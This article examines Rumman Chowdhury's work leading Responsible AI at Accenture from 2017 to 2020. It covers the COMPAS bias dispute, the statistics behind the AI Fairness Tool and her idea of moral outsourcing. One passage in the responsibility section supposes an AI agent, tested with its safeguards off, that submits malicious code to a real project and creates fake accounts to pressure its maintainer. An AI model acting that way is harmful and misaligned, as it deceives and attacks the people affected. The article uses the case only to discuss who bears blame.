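# Rumman Chowdhury as Accenture's Global Lead for Responsible AI, 2017–2020

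## What was the job, and why did a consulting firm create it?

Rumman Chowdhury is an American data scientist with a doctorate in political science. She was the first person to lead Responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, holding the post from January 2017 to November 2020. Responsible AI is the practice of finding and reducing the harms of AI systems inside organisations, through technical tests, rules and lines of accountability. At Accenture she advised companies, spoke often in public about bias in software and led work on the AI Fairness Tool, a program for detecting and reducing such bias. She later founded Parity, a company that audited AI systems, and ran the machine-learning ethics team at Twitter.

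Companies and governments hire consulting firms such as Accenture to plan a change, build the technology for it and sometimes run the result. In a company fact sheet, Accenture reported net revenue of $34.9 billion for the 2017 fiscal year and a workforce of 449,000. AI was a growing part of what it sold. In a 2019 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Accenture described a platform with nearly 250 applications that clients could use without deep expertise in data science. This carried a risk, because companies without the staff to build a model often can't check one either.

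### The COMPAS score

Much of the checking concerned algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an automated system treats or misjudges groups of people. The best-known example of the time came from American courts. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It produces scores from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race. For *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation, reporters at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

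ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would re-offend. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not re-offend, 805 (45 per cent) had such a score, compared with 349 (23 per cent) of the 1,488 white defendants who did not re-offend. These percentages are false positive rates, the share of actual negatives (here, people who did not re-offend) that a model wrongly labels positive. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants. Among people who did re-offend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

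Northpointe rejected the analysis, as did *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in *Federal Probation* that blamed faulty statistics. The company based its defence on a different measure, the share of people with medium or high COMPAS scores who went on to re-offend. In ProPublica's own tables, that share was close to equal, at 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things.

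An imperfect risk score cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across two groups that re-offend at different rates. In ProPublica's data, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants re-offended. Suppose a score caught 60 per cent of the people in each group who would re-offend and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the rest. Among 100 Black defendants, it would flag about 31 correctly and 15 wrongly, so 67 per cent of its flags would be right. Among 100 white defendants, it would flag about 23 correctly and 18 wrongly, so only 56 per cent would be right. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because a programmer cannot settle that by improving the code.

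Businesses that used models for hiring, lending or insurance faced the same kind of decision. Insurance Journal (2018) cited the ProPublica finding when it reported on Accenture's new tool. In the article, Chowdhury said the firm's clients felt ill-equipped to think about the social and political effects of their algorithms and wanted "help with checks and balances".

### A new post that nobody could define

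Chowdhury had a background in the social sciences. A speaker biography from MIT Technology Review lists two undergraduate degrees from MIT, a master's in quantitative methods from Columbia and a doctorate from the University of California, San Diego. She had worked as a data scientist since 2013, according to VentureBeat's *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury, Accenture*, and was teaching at Metis, a data science boot camp, when Accenture recruited her.

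The teaching left its mark. In a June 2018 interview with TOPBOTS, a publication on AI for business, Chowdhury recalled that students from pure mathematics or programming saw data as a grid, and the grid as the truth. A social scientist wants to know how the numbers got into it. Crime figures, in her example, count arrests and reports, and people in the worst neighbourhoods may not report half of what happens. (The caution applies to the COMPAS dispute too. ProPublica could count new arrests and charges but not new crimes.)

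Chowdhury gave the fullest account of the job to Joshua New in August 2018, in *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*. When she was hired, "nobody knew what it actually meant or what it would entail". By her account, Accenture knew only that AI would affect everything it did and that it should approach the technology ethically. The idea fit within its existing sustainability and responsible-business practice. Accenture wanted someone who understood both the technology and how people and institutions react to it.

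Chowdhury spent the first year on what she called "awareness and evangelizing". The second year was supposed to turn principles into action, which proved harder. Declarations such as "AI should do no harm" were common, but she found them nearly useless as instructions because they left unclear whether harm meant physical or psychological harm, and to whom. By the summer of 2018 her team had shown the AI Fairness Tool in public. She planned a second tool to explain a model's decisions and hoped to produce a new prototype every quarter, though she admitted the team might miss that goal.

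Chowdhury told New that her mandate was to "build solutions and create a business out of it", and said she relished the chance. This largely explains why a consulting firm would create the post, since Accenture wanted a service it could sell.

She also thought clients would buy because regulation lagged behind the technology and customers no longer accepted legal compliance as enough. She told TOPBOTS that Google had broken no law when its image software labelled Black people as gorillas, but that the public thought the company should have known better. In her experience, companies wanted regulation because they wanted to know how to stay out of trouble. All of these explanations date from about eighteen months after the job began. They describe the demand Chowdhury found, which may not be the demand Accenture foresaw when it hired her.

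### Why "responsible" and not "ethical"

The word "responsible" in the title was a deliberate choice. Chowdhury told New that she did not think it was her place to tell people what morality is, and she told TOPBOTS that somebody who works for Accenture cannot instruct another company in ethics. She could instead ask a client for its core values and mission, and then ask whether its AI served them. She jokingly called this her "easy out". She gave the example that if Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook exists to connect people, one can ask whether its algorithms are helping people to connect.

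The method could take a conversation beyond what the law required. One client, a bank that she did not name, wanted help setting rules for its use of AI. Besides compliance, its managers were worried about what AI would do to jobs, and Chowdhury traced that worry to the bank's own code of business ethics. She saw her work as dealing with the "gray area of things that are bad but not illegal", such as an image search for chief executives that returns mostly white men. The results may reflect the world accurately, and no law specifies whether a search engine should show the world as it is or as people would like it to be.

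Accenture adopted the approach as policy, or at least in its language, and told NIST that organisations should derive their AI ethics from their core values and mission statement. In 2023, Chowdhury said on a podcast by the law firm Ropes & Gray that people had grown squeamish about the word "ethical" because it implied a moral framework. Then "responsible" began to bother them too, she said, because they asked to whom, and whether it meant liable, and the field moved on to "trustworthy".

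### The daily work

Chowdhury told TOPBOTS that the role involved "a lot of flying around." Most clients wanted to know how to govern AI within their own company, though she had expected technical questions about how to see inside an opaque model. Data scientists had to start talking to the legal department, and managers had to understand what the data scientists told them, but these groups were not used to each other.

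MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021) describes the job as translation. Data scientists, lawyers and executives seemed to speak different languages, and Chowdhury's team went back and forth between them until they had a shared understanding of what a model was doing. Auditing one model this way could take months.

Some of the work was teaching. A data scientist who didn't know that lenders in Chicago once refused loans to whole Black neighbourhoods might not see why a model that judges creditworthiness by postcode would discriminate by race. Chowdhury's team offered ethics training, a playbook of good practice and panels of outside experts. It also ran design workshops. In one exercise, "break your toy", participants sketched a product, imagined lying, cheating and stealing their way around it, then worked out how to repair the weak points and when in development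 they could have caught them. Chowdhury was also adapting the privacy impact assessment, an established form for recording how a project handles personal data, so that companies would have a written record to consult when an algorithm went wrong.

Chowdhury told TOPBOTS that she could not walk into a company and announce a six-month process for validating a model, because nobody would adopt it. Yet careful audits were taking months, and this delay was one of the problems she set out to fix when she left to start Parity.

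### What the record contains

Her rank is unclear. The MIT Technology Review biography calls her a Senior Principal, MoneyShow's *Rumman Chowdhury* a senior manager, and Analytics Frontiers' *Rumman Chowdhury* a "Responsible AI Lead and Analytics Executive". The biographies are undated, so they cannot show whether she was promoted from one title to another. They consistently describe her work as responsible AI and usually place her in Accenture Applied Intelligence, the firm's data and AI arm. *Auditing algorithms for bias* (Chowdhury and Mulani, 2018) credits that unit with developing the fairness tool.

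There is less information about the team. Chowdhury, Caryn Tan, Deborah Santiago and Benjamin Jones wrote the August 2018 technical paper that Accenture attached to its NIST letter. Chowdhury mentioned a co-lead to New without giving a name. None of these accounts gives the team's size, its budget or what it earned, which would help in judging whether the business she was told to create ever became substantial.

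Named clients are nearly as scarce. Chowdhury told CRN, in *Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool'*, that finance and health-care companies had shown early interest while the tool was still in beta testing. The only named client is Allied Irish Banks, which piloted the tool, according to Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Confidentiality is normal in consulting, so the lack of names does not mean that there was little work, but it leaves outsiders unable to check what the advice changed.

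### Selling AI and checking it

Accenture made money when clients adopted AI, and it was also building a business in helping them consider the risks. The NIST letter advertises the platform in its early pages and later presents Responsible AI as one of Accenture's offerings. A team in that position has a reason to find problems that clients can fix, but little reason to conclude that a client should not use the system at all.

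The arrangement is common. In a survey of auditing, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, classes consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte as "second-party" auditors, meaning contracted vendors. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for government-required audits with professional auditors, fixed standards and public oversight. Accenture did not sell certificates, and it told NIST that assessments should start conversations, not "certify" a technology as fair. This position acknowledged the limits of the method, but it also meant that assessments produced no verdict anyone could enforce.

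Using a client's own values as the standard also leaves out the people its model judges. The 2018 technical paper bases a company's definition of fairness on its core business values, the requirements of its industry and its idea of a successful product. Northpointe could have passed such a test with COMPAS, since it valued reliable flags and its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. The Black defendants who received undeserved high scores had no part in choosing that measure. A company that breaks its own promises may also face few consequences. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Computer Weekly that bad publicity is the only incentive behind corporate ethics frameworks, and that even this rarely moves a share price. The NIST letter did call for giving people the means to act against harm, and Chowdhury urged technologists to consult local communities and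 civil liberties groups, but clients could decline these recommendations.

Chowdhury answered the commercial worry by arguing that responsible practice is good business. "Brakes help a car go faster," she said in SiliconANGLE's *Meet the social scientist ushering in an era of ethical responsibility* (2019), because people take more risks when they know that something will stop them in time. She made a similar argument after leaving Accenture, telling Tech Brew in *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) that engineers without guidelines will drive off the road. The argument is plausible, and it suited a firm that needed clients to pay for safeguards. She supported it mostly with her experience with clients, plus a demonstration on public German credit data in which a fairer model also cost the bank less. She conceded to TOPBOTS that fairness "may not be immediately profitable,"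 and when the interviewer asked what kept her up at night, her first answer was "Unfettered capitalism!" She also said that Accenture had paid an outside group to assess the firm's practices, but she did not name the group or describe its findings.

The evidence for the objection is also mostly circumstantial. An Accenture job advertisement lists supporting "client sales conversations and proposals" as a duty of Responsible AI staff, and Amazon's *Accenture and AWS Collaborate to Help Organizations Scale Adoption of AI Responsibly* presents the service in 2024 as a way to adopt more AI, but both date from after Chowdhury's time in the job.

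The National Data Analytics Solution (2019), a programme of several British police forces, asked the West Midlands police ethics committee to consider a model that would give everyone known to the police a risk score for committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The programme's slides on the model carry Accenture's copyright line, which suggests that the firm was involved. Futurism later reported that the police had abandoned the model before using it, after finding a coding error in the definition of its training data. So while Chowdhury was advising companies on fairness, Accenture appears to have been helping to build a score much like COMPAS. No known evidence links her team to the project or shows that Accenture asked the team to look at it.

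## How did the AI Fairness Tool work, and how far could it correct bias?

The AI Fairness Tool checked and adjusted classification models, which sort people into groups such as good and bad credit risks. It began as a prototype from a five-day study group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, on 16–20 April 2018. Accenture set the task and, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*, wanted the research on fairness organized into a manageable form, with charts to help people discuss it. The charts had to show how much accuracy a fairer model would lose and how much money it would cost. The group used bank lending as its example and tested the German Credit Data, a public set of 1,000 loan records with 20 facts about each applicant.

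Most members were doctoral students or young researchers, from fields as far apart as neuroscience and particle physics. One was Caryn Tan, who managed Accenture's Responsible AI practice in the UK and explained how the firm worked with clients. The report gives the total as fourteen members but lists only twelve, and Chowdhury is not among those listed. Less than eight weeks later, she showed the tool in public for the first time at the CogX conference in London.

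### Whose tool was it, and was it the first?

Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* gives Chowdhury the main credit for the tool, "with the assistance of" the study group. In their 2018 Harvard Business Review article, Chowdhury and Mulani gave the group more credit, writing that an early prototype came out of it and thanking the academics. The group's own account, in which its members repaired the data, tested ways of moving thresholds and drew the charts, supports this. Chowdhury led the practice that presented the result as a product, and she told New that a talk on 21 definitions of fairness had inspired it. It is unclear how much of the group's code survived. By 2020 other people were running the work. Accenture's flyer on the pilot with Allied Irish Banks names four of its own staff and two from the bank, but not Chowdhury.

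The tool was not the first of its kind in the industry. Axios reported it alongside two others that were already in use. Facebook's Fairness Flow looked for bias against particular groups, and the recruiting company Pymetrics had built Audit-AI to check its own hiring algorithms and was now releasing the code. Researchers had been building such tools for longer. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind IBM's open toolkit, lists several earlier packages, two of which, Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison, could reduce bias as well as detect it. Accenture may have been the first large consulting firm to offer clients such a tool.

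### Finding the proxies

The tool had three parts. The study group documented its methods with formulas, but the product is known mainly from interviews and short articles, so it may differ in places from what the group documented.

The first part dealt with proxies, such as the postcodes that can stand in for race. Salary and profession can carry traces of gender in the same way. To find those traces, the study group used mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

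$$MI(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the share of people who have both values, and p(x)p(y) is what that share would be if the variables were unrelated. Suppose that half of 100 applicants are women and half work part-time. If 25 of the part-timers are women, the score is zero. If 40 are, it is about 0.28 on a scale the group adjusted to run from 0 to 1, and a lender should be suspicious of part-time work as a predictor.

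The measure works only on discrete categories, so the group sorted continuous variables such as age into at most five bins. It detects only association, although Chowdhury told New that this part of the tool could reveal "indirect causal links". Insurance Journal reported her as saying that the technique "essentially eliminates" bias, but mutual information does not remove bias. In the prototype, a separate step did that using a different method, and the product probably combined the two steps. Chowdhury told CRN that the tool first shows the user the relationship and then removes the bias from the variable.

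### The 80 per cent rule and the repair

The second part concerned disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention group membership produces unequal outcomes for different groups. The usual test divides one group's approval rate by the other's. If a bank approves 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.70. That is below the 0.80 required by the 80 per cent rule, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to US guidelines on selecting employees. The bank would have to approve at least 48 per cent of women to pass. Failing the test is not in itself illegal, since an employer, for example, can argue that the business needs the hiring requirement.

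For the repair, the study group borrowed a method from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. Their idea is that if nobody can guess a person's gender from the rest of the data, no model that uses only that data can treat men and women very differently. They measure the guessing by its balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates:

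$$BER=\frac{P(\text{guess woman}\mid\text{man})+P(\text{guess man}\mid\text{woman})}{2}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect guesser scores 0. (The Alan Turing Institute's report misprints the formula and averages the correct guesses, so a perfect guesser's score would wrongly indicate fairness.) In the bank example, someone who guesses "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal is wrong about 42 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, which averages to 0.41. Feldman and colleagues proved that a score indicates a problem if it is below one half minus an eighth of the disadvantaged group's approval rate. That threshold is about 0.45 in this example, so the bank fails the guessing test as well as the 80 per cent rule.

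The repair then changes the data until the guessing fails. Each person keeps their rank within their own group, but the groups' values move to a shared distribution. Feldman and colleagues give an invented example of a test on which women score much higher than men. A man near the top of the men's list has 500, and a woman at the same rank among women has 750. After a full repair, both have 625. A half repair would move each score halfway, to 562.5 for the man and 687.5 for the woman.

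This works as promised, but it discards information. If the original gap was related to loan repayment, the model loses that information, which is why the study group advised against removing disparate impact completely. The method also needs values that can be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories before they began. In credit data, the purpose of the loan is one such category.

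It is hard to tell whether the product did the same. Chowdhury and Mulani wrote that the second part checked how a model's errors were distributed across groups and evened them out, with the user setting the "degree of repair". That phrase sounds like Feldman's method, but evening out errors is a different goal, because a model can be wrong equally often about men and women and still approve far more men.

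### Moving the thresholds

The third part worked on the model's output. A credit model gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. The study group used separate thresholds for applicants under 30 and those 30 or over, and moved them until both groups had the same false positive rate, which is the share of bad credit risks who get a loan.

The dataset assigned a cost of five units to lending to a bad risk and one unit to refusing a good one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants are bad risks and that a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate from 40 to 30 per cent. The bank makes 30 fewer bad loans and saves 150 units, so it gains overall if it turns away fewer than 150 additional good customers. The group plotted such costs for different false positive rates and sketched a slider that would update fairness, accuracy and cost together, but ran out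 of time to build it. A chart like this was probably the most useful thing a consultant could bring to a meeting, because it showed the bank what each false positive rate would cost.

However, equalizing false positive rates is an odd choice for a fairness tool. It gives bad credit risks in each group the same chance of being approved, but does little for creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses. These refusals are false negatives, and the people refused have the strongest complaint against the bank. The study group did describe the measure that would help them, called equal opportunity, which gives creditworthy people in each group the same chance of approval.

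The group's report defends equal false positive rates partly on the ground that a bank can measure them on later loans. This is a mistake, because a bank can count defaults only among the people it lent to, and to calculate a false positive rate it would also need to know how many of the people it refused would have defaulted. The report suggests lending to a random sample of the population to get better data. That would let the bank estimate the missing number, but it would lose money on the extra defaults.

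### The trouble with "predictive parity"

Chowdhury told New that the third part "creates predictive parity", by which she meant equal false positive rates. Insurance Journal used the term for equal false positive and false negative rates. The research literature uses it differently. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines predictive parity as equal precision, meaning that a positive prediction is right equally often in each group. Northpointe defended COMPAS by this standard, while ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates. The tool's third part therefore addressed the kind of disparity ProPublica had objected to, but Chowdhury and Insurance Journal described it with the term for Northpointe's standard.

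The mix-up matters because these two goals conflict, as the COMPAS figures showed. Chouldechova's proof takes one line of algebra:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR$$

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group who are good risks, PPV is precision, and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of good risks whom the bank approves. For example, a bank might have two groups of 2,000 applicants that differ only in their share of good risks, which is 70 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. In both groups, the bank approves 90 per cent of the good risks, and 80 per cent of the applicants it approves are good risks.

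In the first group, the bank approves 1,260 good risks. For these to be 80 per cent of approvals, it must also approve 315 of the 600 bad risks, a false positive rate of 0.525. In the second group, it approves 900 good risks and 225 of the 1,000 bad ones, a rate of 0.225. So the model has predictive parity in Chouldechova's sense, but bad risks in the first group are more than twice as likely to get a loan than those in the second.

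If both groups instead have a false positive rate of 0.3, and 90 per cent of good risks are still approved, precision is 87.5 per cent in the first group but 75 per cent in the second.

| | Equal precision | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, first and second group | 80% and 80% | 87.5% and 75% |
| False positive rate | 52.5% and 22.5% | 30% and 30% |
| Approval rate | 78.75% and 56.25% | 72% and 60% |
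| Ratio of approval rates | 0.71 (fails 80% rule) | 0.83 (passes) |

Chowdhury also said that her team chose predictive parity because it had legal precedent. The precedent she had in mind concerns disparate impact, which is about who gets approved, and the 80 per cent rule does not measure errors. Equal error rates satisfy the rule in this example, but they would not if the gap between the groups were wider.

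### What the German data could not show

The German Credit Data records whether borrowers kept to their loan contracts, according to the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The study group mistakenly believed that it recorded which applicants got a loan and not who repaid. Everyone in the data had already received a loan, between 1973 and 1975, from a bank in southern Germany. The data therefore omits the applicants the bank turned away, the people most needed for a fairness test. The 70 per cent of "good" cases also does not reflect real lending, because the compilers deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than was typical.

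The gender data has a worse problem. The original data has a single column for sex and marital status, which the group split in two. In 2019 Grömping traced the records back to German sources and found that the published code table was wrong. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. The group's repair "with respect to gender" therefore corrected for something other than gender. Its threshold experiment used age, so this error does not affect it.

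The group met a year before the correction, so it could hardly have known about the error. The mistake is harder to excuse in later research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls experiments that extract sex from this data "noisy at best", yet *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still lists gender among the data's attributes. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey of 200 datasets in which German Credit was the third most popular in fairness research.

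Accenture used the same data in its public demonstration, where, Insurance Journal reported, making error rates more equal also made the model more accurate. That can happen, but one old and lopsided sample is weak evidence of how often it does. The sample is also small. With 100 bad risks in a group, a measured false positive rate of 40 per cent could easily reflect a true rate of 31 or 49 per cent. The study group saw a difference in accuracy between its two age groups but did not test whether it was statistically significant.

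Chowdhury told Axios that the tool worked best on classification models and needed fixed variables, not continuous ones. Age, for example, had to be divided into categories, and a cut at 30 would put people aged 31 and 64 in the same group.

### Could a bank legally use it?

A bank that requires a score of 0.6 from men and 0.5 from women is using sex to decide who gets a loan. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by sex, age, race or marital status, as Microsoft (2020) noted in a white paper on its own fairness toolkit. A man refused with a score of 0.55 could object that a woman with the same score would get the loan, even if the bank lowered the threshold for women to correct for a biased model. The data repair raises a similar doubt, because it also requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

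One of the study group's experiments avoided this problem by building the fairness requirement into the model's training instead of adjusting scores afterwards. The model can then assess new applicants without data on which group they belong to. This method was also more accurate than moving thresholds for the same degree of fairness. It is less convenient because the bank has to retrain its model, and it is unclear from Accenture's public descriptions whether the product offered this option.

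Ignoring sex and race is not a safe choice either. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, calls that approach largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct the missing traits from other data. A lender has to look at protected traits to detect bias, but may face legal trouble for using them to correct it.

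### Who sets the dial

Chowdhury and Mulani opened their article with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in 1971 what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, income or place in society. They wondered whether AI could provide such a veil. The tool they described does not, because its user picks the sensitive variables, the degree of repair and the acceptable false positive rate, and in practice that user is the bank, which knows its own position. A Rawlsian version would give those choices to people who did not know whether they would be the lender, the good customer or the refused applicant.

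Chowdhury never presented the tool as an automatic judge of fairness. "People seem to want a push-button solution that will somehow magically solve fairness," she told Insurance Journal, and she called that expectation unrealistic. She thought the tool was useful because it made the trade-off visible, and she wanted engineers to take the decision to their superiors. Eight years later, Chhun and colleagues reached much the same view, arguing that firms should state their trade-offs openly and not leave them to the modelling team.

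### Use and results

The tool's only documented use is the pilot at Allied Irish Banks. In its flyer, Accenture says that the bank brought several disciplines to the problem and that different teams could use the tool's outputs. It doesn't say which model they tested, what bias they found or whether any customer got a different decision, and it gives no approval rates from before and after. The study group had advised further testing of its methods before anyone applied them to real people, but any testing Accenture did between April and the pilot is not public. The Alan Turing Institute published the group's report in February 2019, eight months after the launch.

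Research on similar tools suggests that low adoption would be normal. *Bita* (2025) finds that few people use fairness-testing tools, and attributes this to broken software, thin documentation and the assumption that users are experts in machine learning. On the last point, Chowdhury told Axios that people did not need to be experienced coders to use Accenture's tool. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes interviews in which practitioners also wanted toolkits to teach them the concepts.

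Many AI teams don't use explicit fairness metrics. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), researchers asked 26 people who work on AI how they check for fairness. Three said they used explicit fairness metrics, while eleven relied on ordinary performance measures as a stand-in. Teams often put delivery deadlines ahead of fairness.

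## What did Chowdhury argue about blame, ethics and company practice?

Chowdhury's best-known idea from these years was "moral outsourcing", her term for when people avoid responsibility by blaming a machine for what they decided or built themselves. She used the phrase as the title of an October 2017 Forbes article and a TEDx talk that went online in June 2018.

In the talk she said that nobody calls a toaster racist or a laptop sexist, though people describe AI that way. She argued that this blames the software instead of the people who made it. She objected in a similar way to the fear that machines will take people's jobs. Because an employer decides to buy the machine and dismiss the worker, she argued, the worker should be angry at the employer.

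By February 2019 she was using the phrase more broadly. In SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019), an interview from an Accenture event in San Francisco, she applied it to technologists who feel like cogs in a company. Each contributes a small part, thinks "Who am I to question it?" and leaves responsibility for the whole to somebody else. The two failings need different remedies. An executive who blames an algorithm is hiding his own power and needs to own up, but a junior engineer who keeps quiet may have very little power and needs a way to object without wrecking her career.

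The argument applies even to complicated models, because somebody still chose the training data, decided what the model was for, tested it or didn't, and put it to use. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's score has still refused the loan. Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss a model, so blaming it usually means that nobody is penalized.

Malik (2023) took up the idea in a newspaper column, *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, which opens with the case of Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man. Police in Georgia stopped him on Louisiana warrants for two thefts in New Orleans. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to the thief, but officers applied for the warrants and could have checked the match first.

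Chowdhury sometimes went further. In London Speaker Bureau's *Rumman Chowdhury in Interview*, she said that AI's outcomes happen "because human beings coded them in". Taken literally, that is wrong for machine learning. Engineers write the procedure that fits a model to data, but the model can pick up patterns, including biases, that none of them knew were there, which is why Accenture needed a tool to find bias.

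### What nobody could foresee

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised an objection on this point in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), well before Chowdhury coined her phrase. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it works and can control what it does. That condition fails when a system keeps learning after its release, because its makers cannot predict its behaviour even in principle. It would then be unfair to blame them for what it does, and the machine cannot properly be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some harms.

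Suppose a laboratory is testing an AI agent, a model that can do tasks on a computer by itself. The testers connect it to the internet and switch off its safeguards against hacking. The agent then submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

People chose the conditions in which the attack happened, though nobody programmed it. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted this act, which is a stricter standard than we apply elsewhere. We blame an owner for letting a dog of unknown temper loose in a park, even though the owner could not have said whom it would bite. The same reasoning applies to anyone who connects an unpredictable model to the open internet.

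The objection therefore weakens Chowdhury's argument about moral outsourcing but does not refute it. People are responsible for the risks they knowingly take with a system, even if they did not decide how it behaves. But the idea of moral outsourcing does not explain how to divide the blame between the company that trained the model and the laboratory that set up the test.

"People did this" is true, but it also does little to help fix the problem. Anyone who wants to prevent a second attack has to study what training did to the model.

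Chowdhury has since applied her idea to AI agents. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, she complained about headlines saying that an AI model erased a company's database, when the news is that a product failed. If a server caught fire, nobody would write that it had deleted data. She found the AI company Anthropic "particularly guilty" of describing its models in human terms, and called the practice theatre. She accepted that a command may be badly specified, or that builders may have failed to block bad decisions. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that humans coded everything in.

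Chowdhury's slogan has nevertheless become blunter. "AI isn't doing anything," she told the podcast Future Around & Find Out in 2026, adding that people are to blame for layoffs and for denied medical cover. Her claim fits these examples, where a manager or an insurer approves the decision, better than it would fit an agent that invented fake accounts on its own. She insists on the wording partly for political reasons, because people feel helpless if AI did it but have someone to hold to account if somebody built a faulty product. In The Rip Current's *Is AI Pessimism Feeding the Powerful?* (2025), she argued that fatalism among AI's critics helps large corporations.

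### Ethical debt

She had the same worry at Accenture. On 19 March 2019 she told reporters in Washington that people would "just give up" if they heard only about the terrible things companies do, according to WashingtonExec's *AI Expert and Data Scientist Rumman Chowdhury's Strategic Launchpad to Ethical AI* (2019). She was there to meet congressional staff and policy groups, and she made an argument meant for companies, which she called ethical debt.

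The phrase resembles "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in code that take more work to fix later. A company that doesn't build its AI ethically from the start takes on a similar debt. At best, she said in remarks that CIO Dive quoted, it faces "a huge reputational risk" and may have to overhaul the system. At worst, it suffers irreparable damage to its reputation and faces legal liability.

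Every consequence on that list falls on the company. In the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023), a technology ethicist uses "ethical debt" to mean the harm to society that builds up when developers fail to think ahead. For example, an applicant rejected because of a biased model is harmed even if the employer never faces any consequences.

Chowdhury's remarks that day suggest that the employer often won't. She pointed out that people cannot see the decisions made about others, so they don't know when software is discriminating against them. A company's obligation to those people is a poor incentive if they don't know they are owed anything. In the COMPAS case, a team of reporters needed thousands of court records to find out who bore the errors. Careful companies, meanwhile, have nothing to show for good work. As with cybersecurity, Chowdhury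 said, "nothing happens is the goal", and it is hard to ask for a budget on that basis.

Her second commercial argument was that companies would not scale ambitious AI until they had worked out how to deal with its ethical consequences. Clients came to her with ambitious ideas, became afraid of what might go wrong and settled for safe projects such as reading bills automatically. Her prediction has failed. Companies have since deployed far more ambitious systems without resolving those ethical questions, and Info-Tech's introduction to her interview describes adoption speeding up while trust declines.

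She offered a choice between two kinds of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. Patrols investigate every project, which she thought unsustainable if AI was going to be everywhere. With alarms, an industry agrees on standards, somebody raises the alarm when a company breaks them, and a governing body responds. The terms come from political science, her own field, where Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used them in 1984 to describe how Congress oversees federal agencies. Alarms take less work for the overseer because the people affected do the watching. But those people often can't see signs of a problem when the algorithm is hidden, so some patrols, such as routine audits, seem unavoidable.

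### From principles to orders

Chowdhury thought statements of principle were too vague to act on. She complained to New that "do no harm" leaves harm undefined, and said, "Good luck operationalizing that." She was referring to documents such as the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California. She told TOPBOTS that a company typically wants its "Ten Commandments of AI", writes down that AI should be fair, asks what fairness is and ends up reading Plato. Her solution was to accept a definition that was not universal and act on it. In VentureBeat's *AI predictions for 2019 from Yann LeCun, Hilary Mason, Andrew Ng*, she asked the field to "move beyond virtue signaling to real action".

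Chowdhury was right about the glut of AI guidelines. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, cites one count of 84 sets in its literature review. They broadly agree with one another, but how to apply them remains very unclear.

Her alternative was to start from the client's own core values, but these can be just as vague. "Respecting individuals", one of her examples, raises the kind of questions she asked about "do no harm": which individuals, and what counts as respect? A mission statement also could not settle the problems she listed for VentureBeat, such as how to share the gains from technology, or how much monitoring a society can allow for security before it becomes a punitive surveillance state. The one real advantage of company values over a public declaration is that the company's leaders can choose an interpretation and order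 staff to follow it.

Chowdhury strongly wanted guidance to come from management. Engineers used to ask her to define fairness so that they could implement it, but she thought such decisions were too heavy for an engineer to make. She gave TOPBOTS the example of a data scientist on a late, over-budget project who suspects that a facial recognition dataset has too few Black people in it. If he tells his manager, the manager shouts at him for holding up the work. He can't stop the project, and it isn't his place to tell the client that its data is discriminatory, so he needs someone he can escalate the problem to.

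In Washington she put this under governance, one of four "pillars", and asked for company-wide standards and a set threshold for bias. The weakness is that the people at the top, who also set the deadlines and the budget, can choose a lenient threshold.

### Twenty-six interviews

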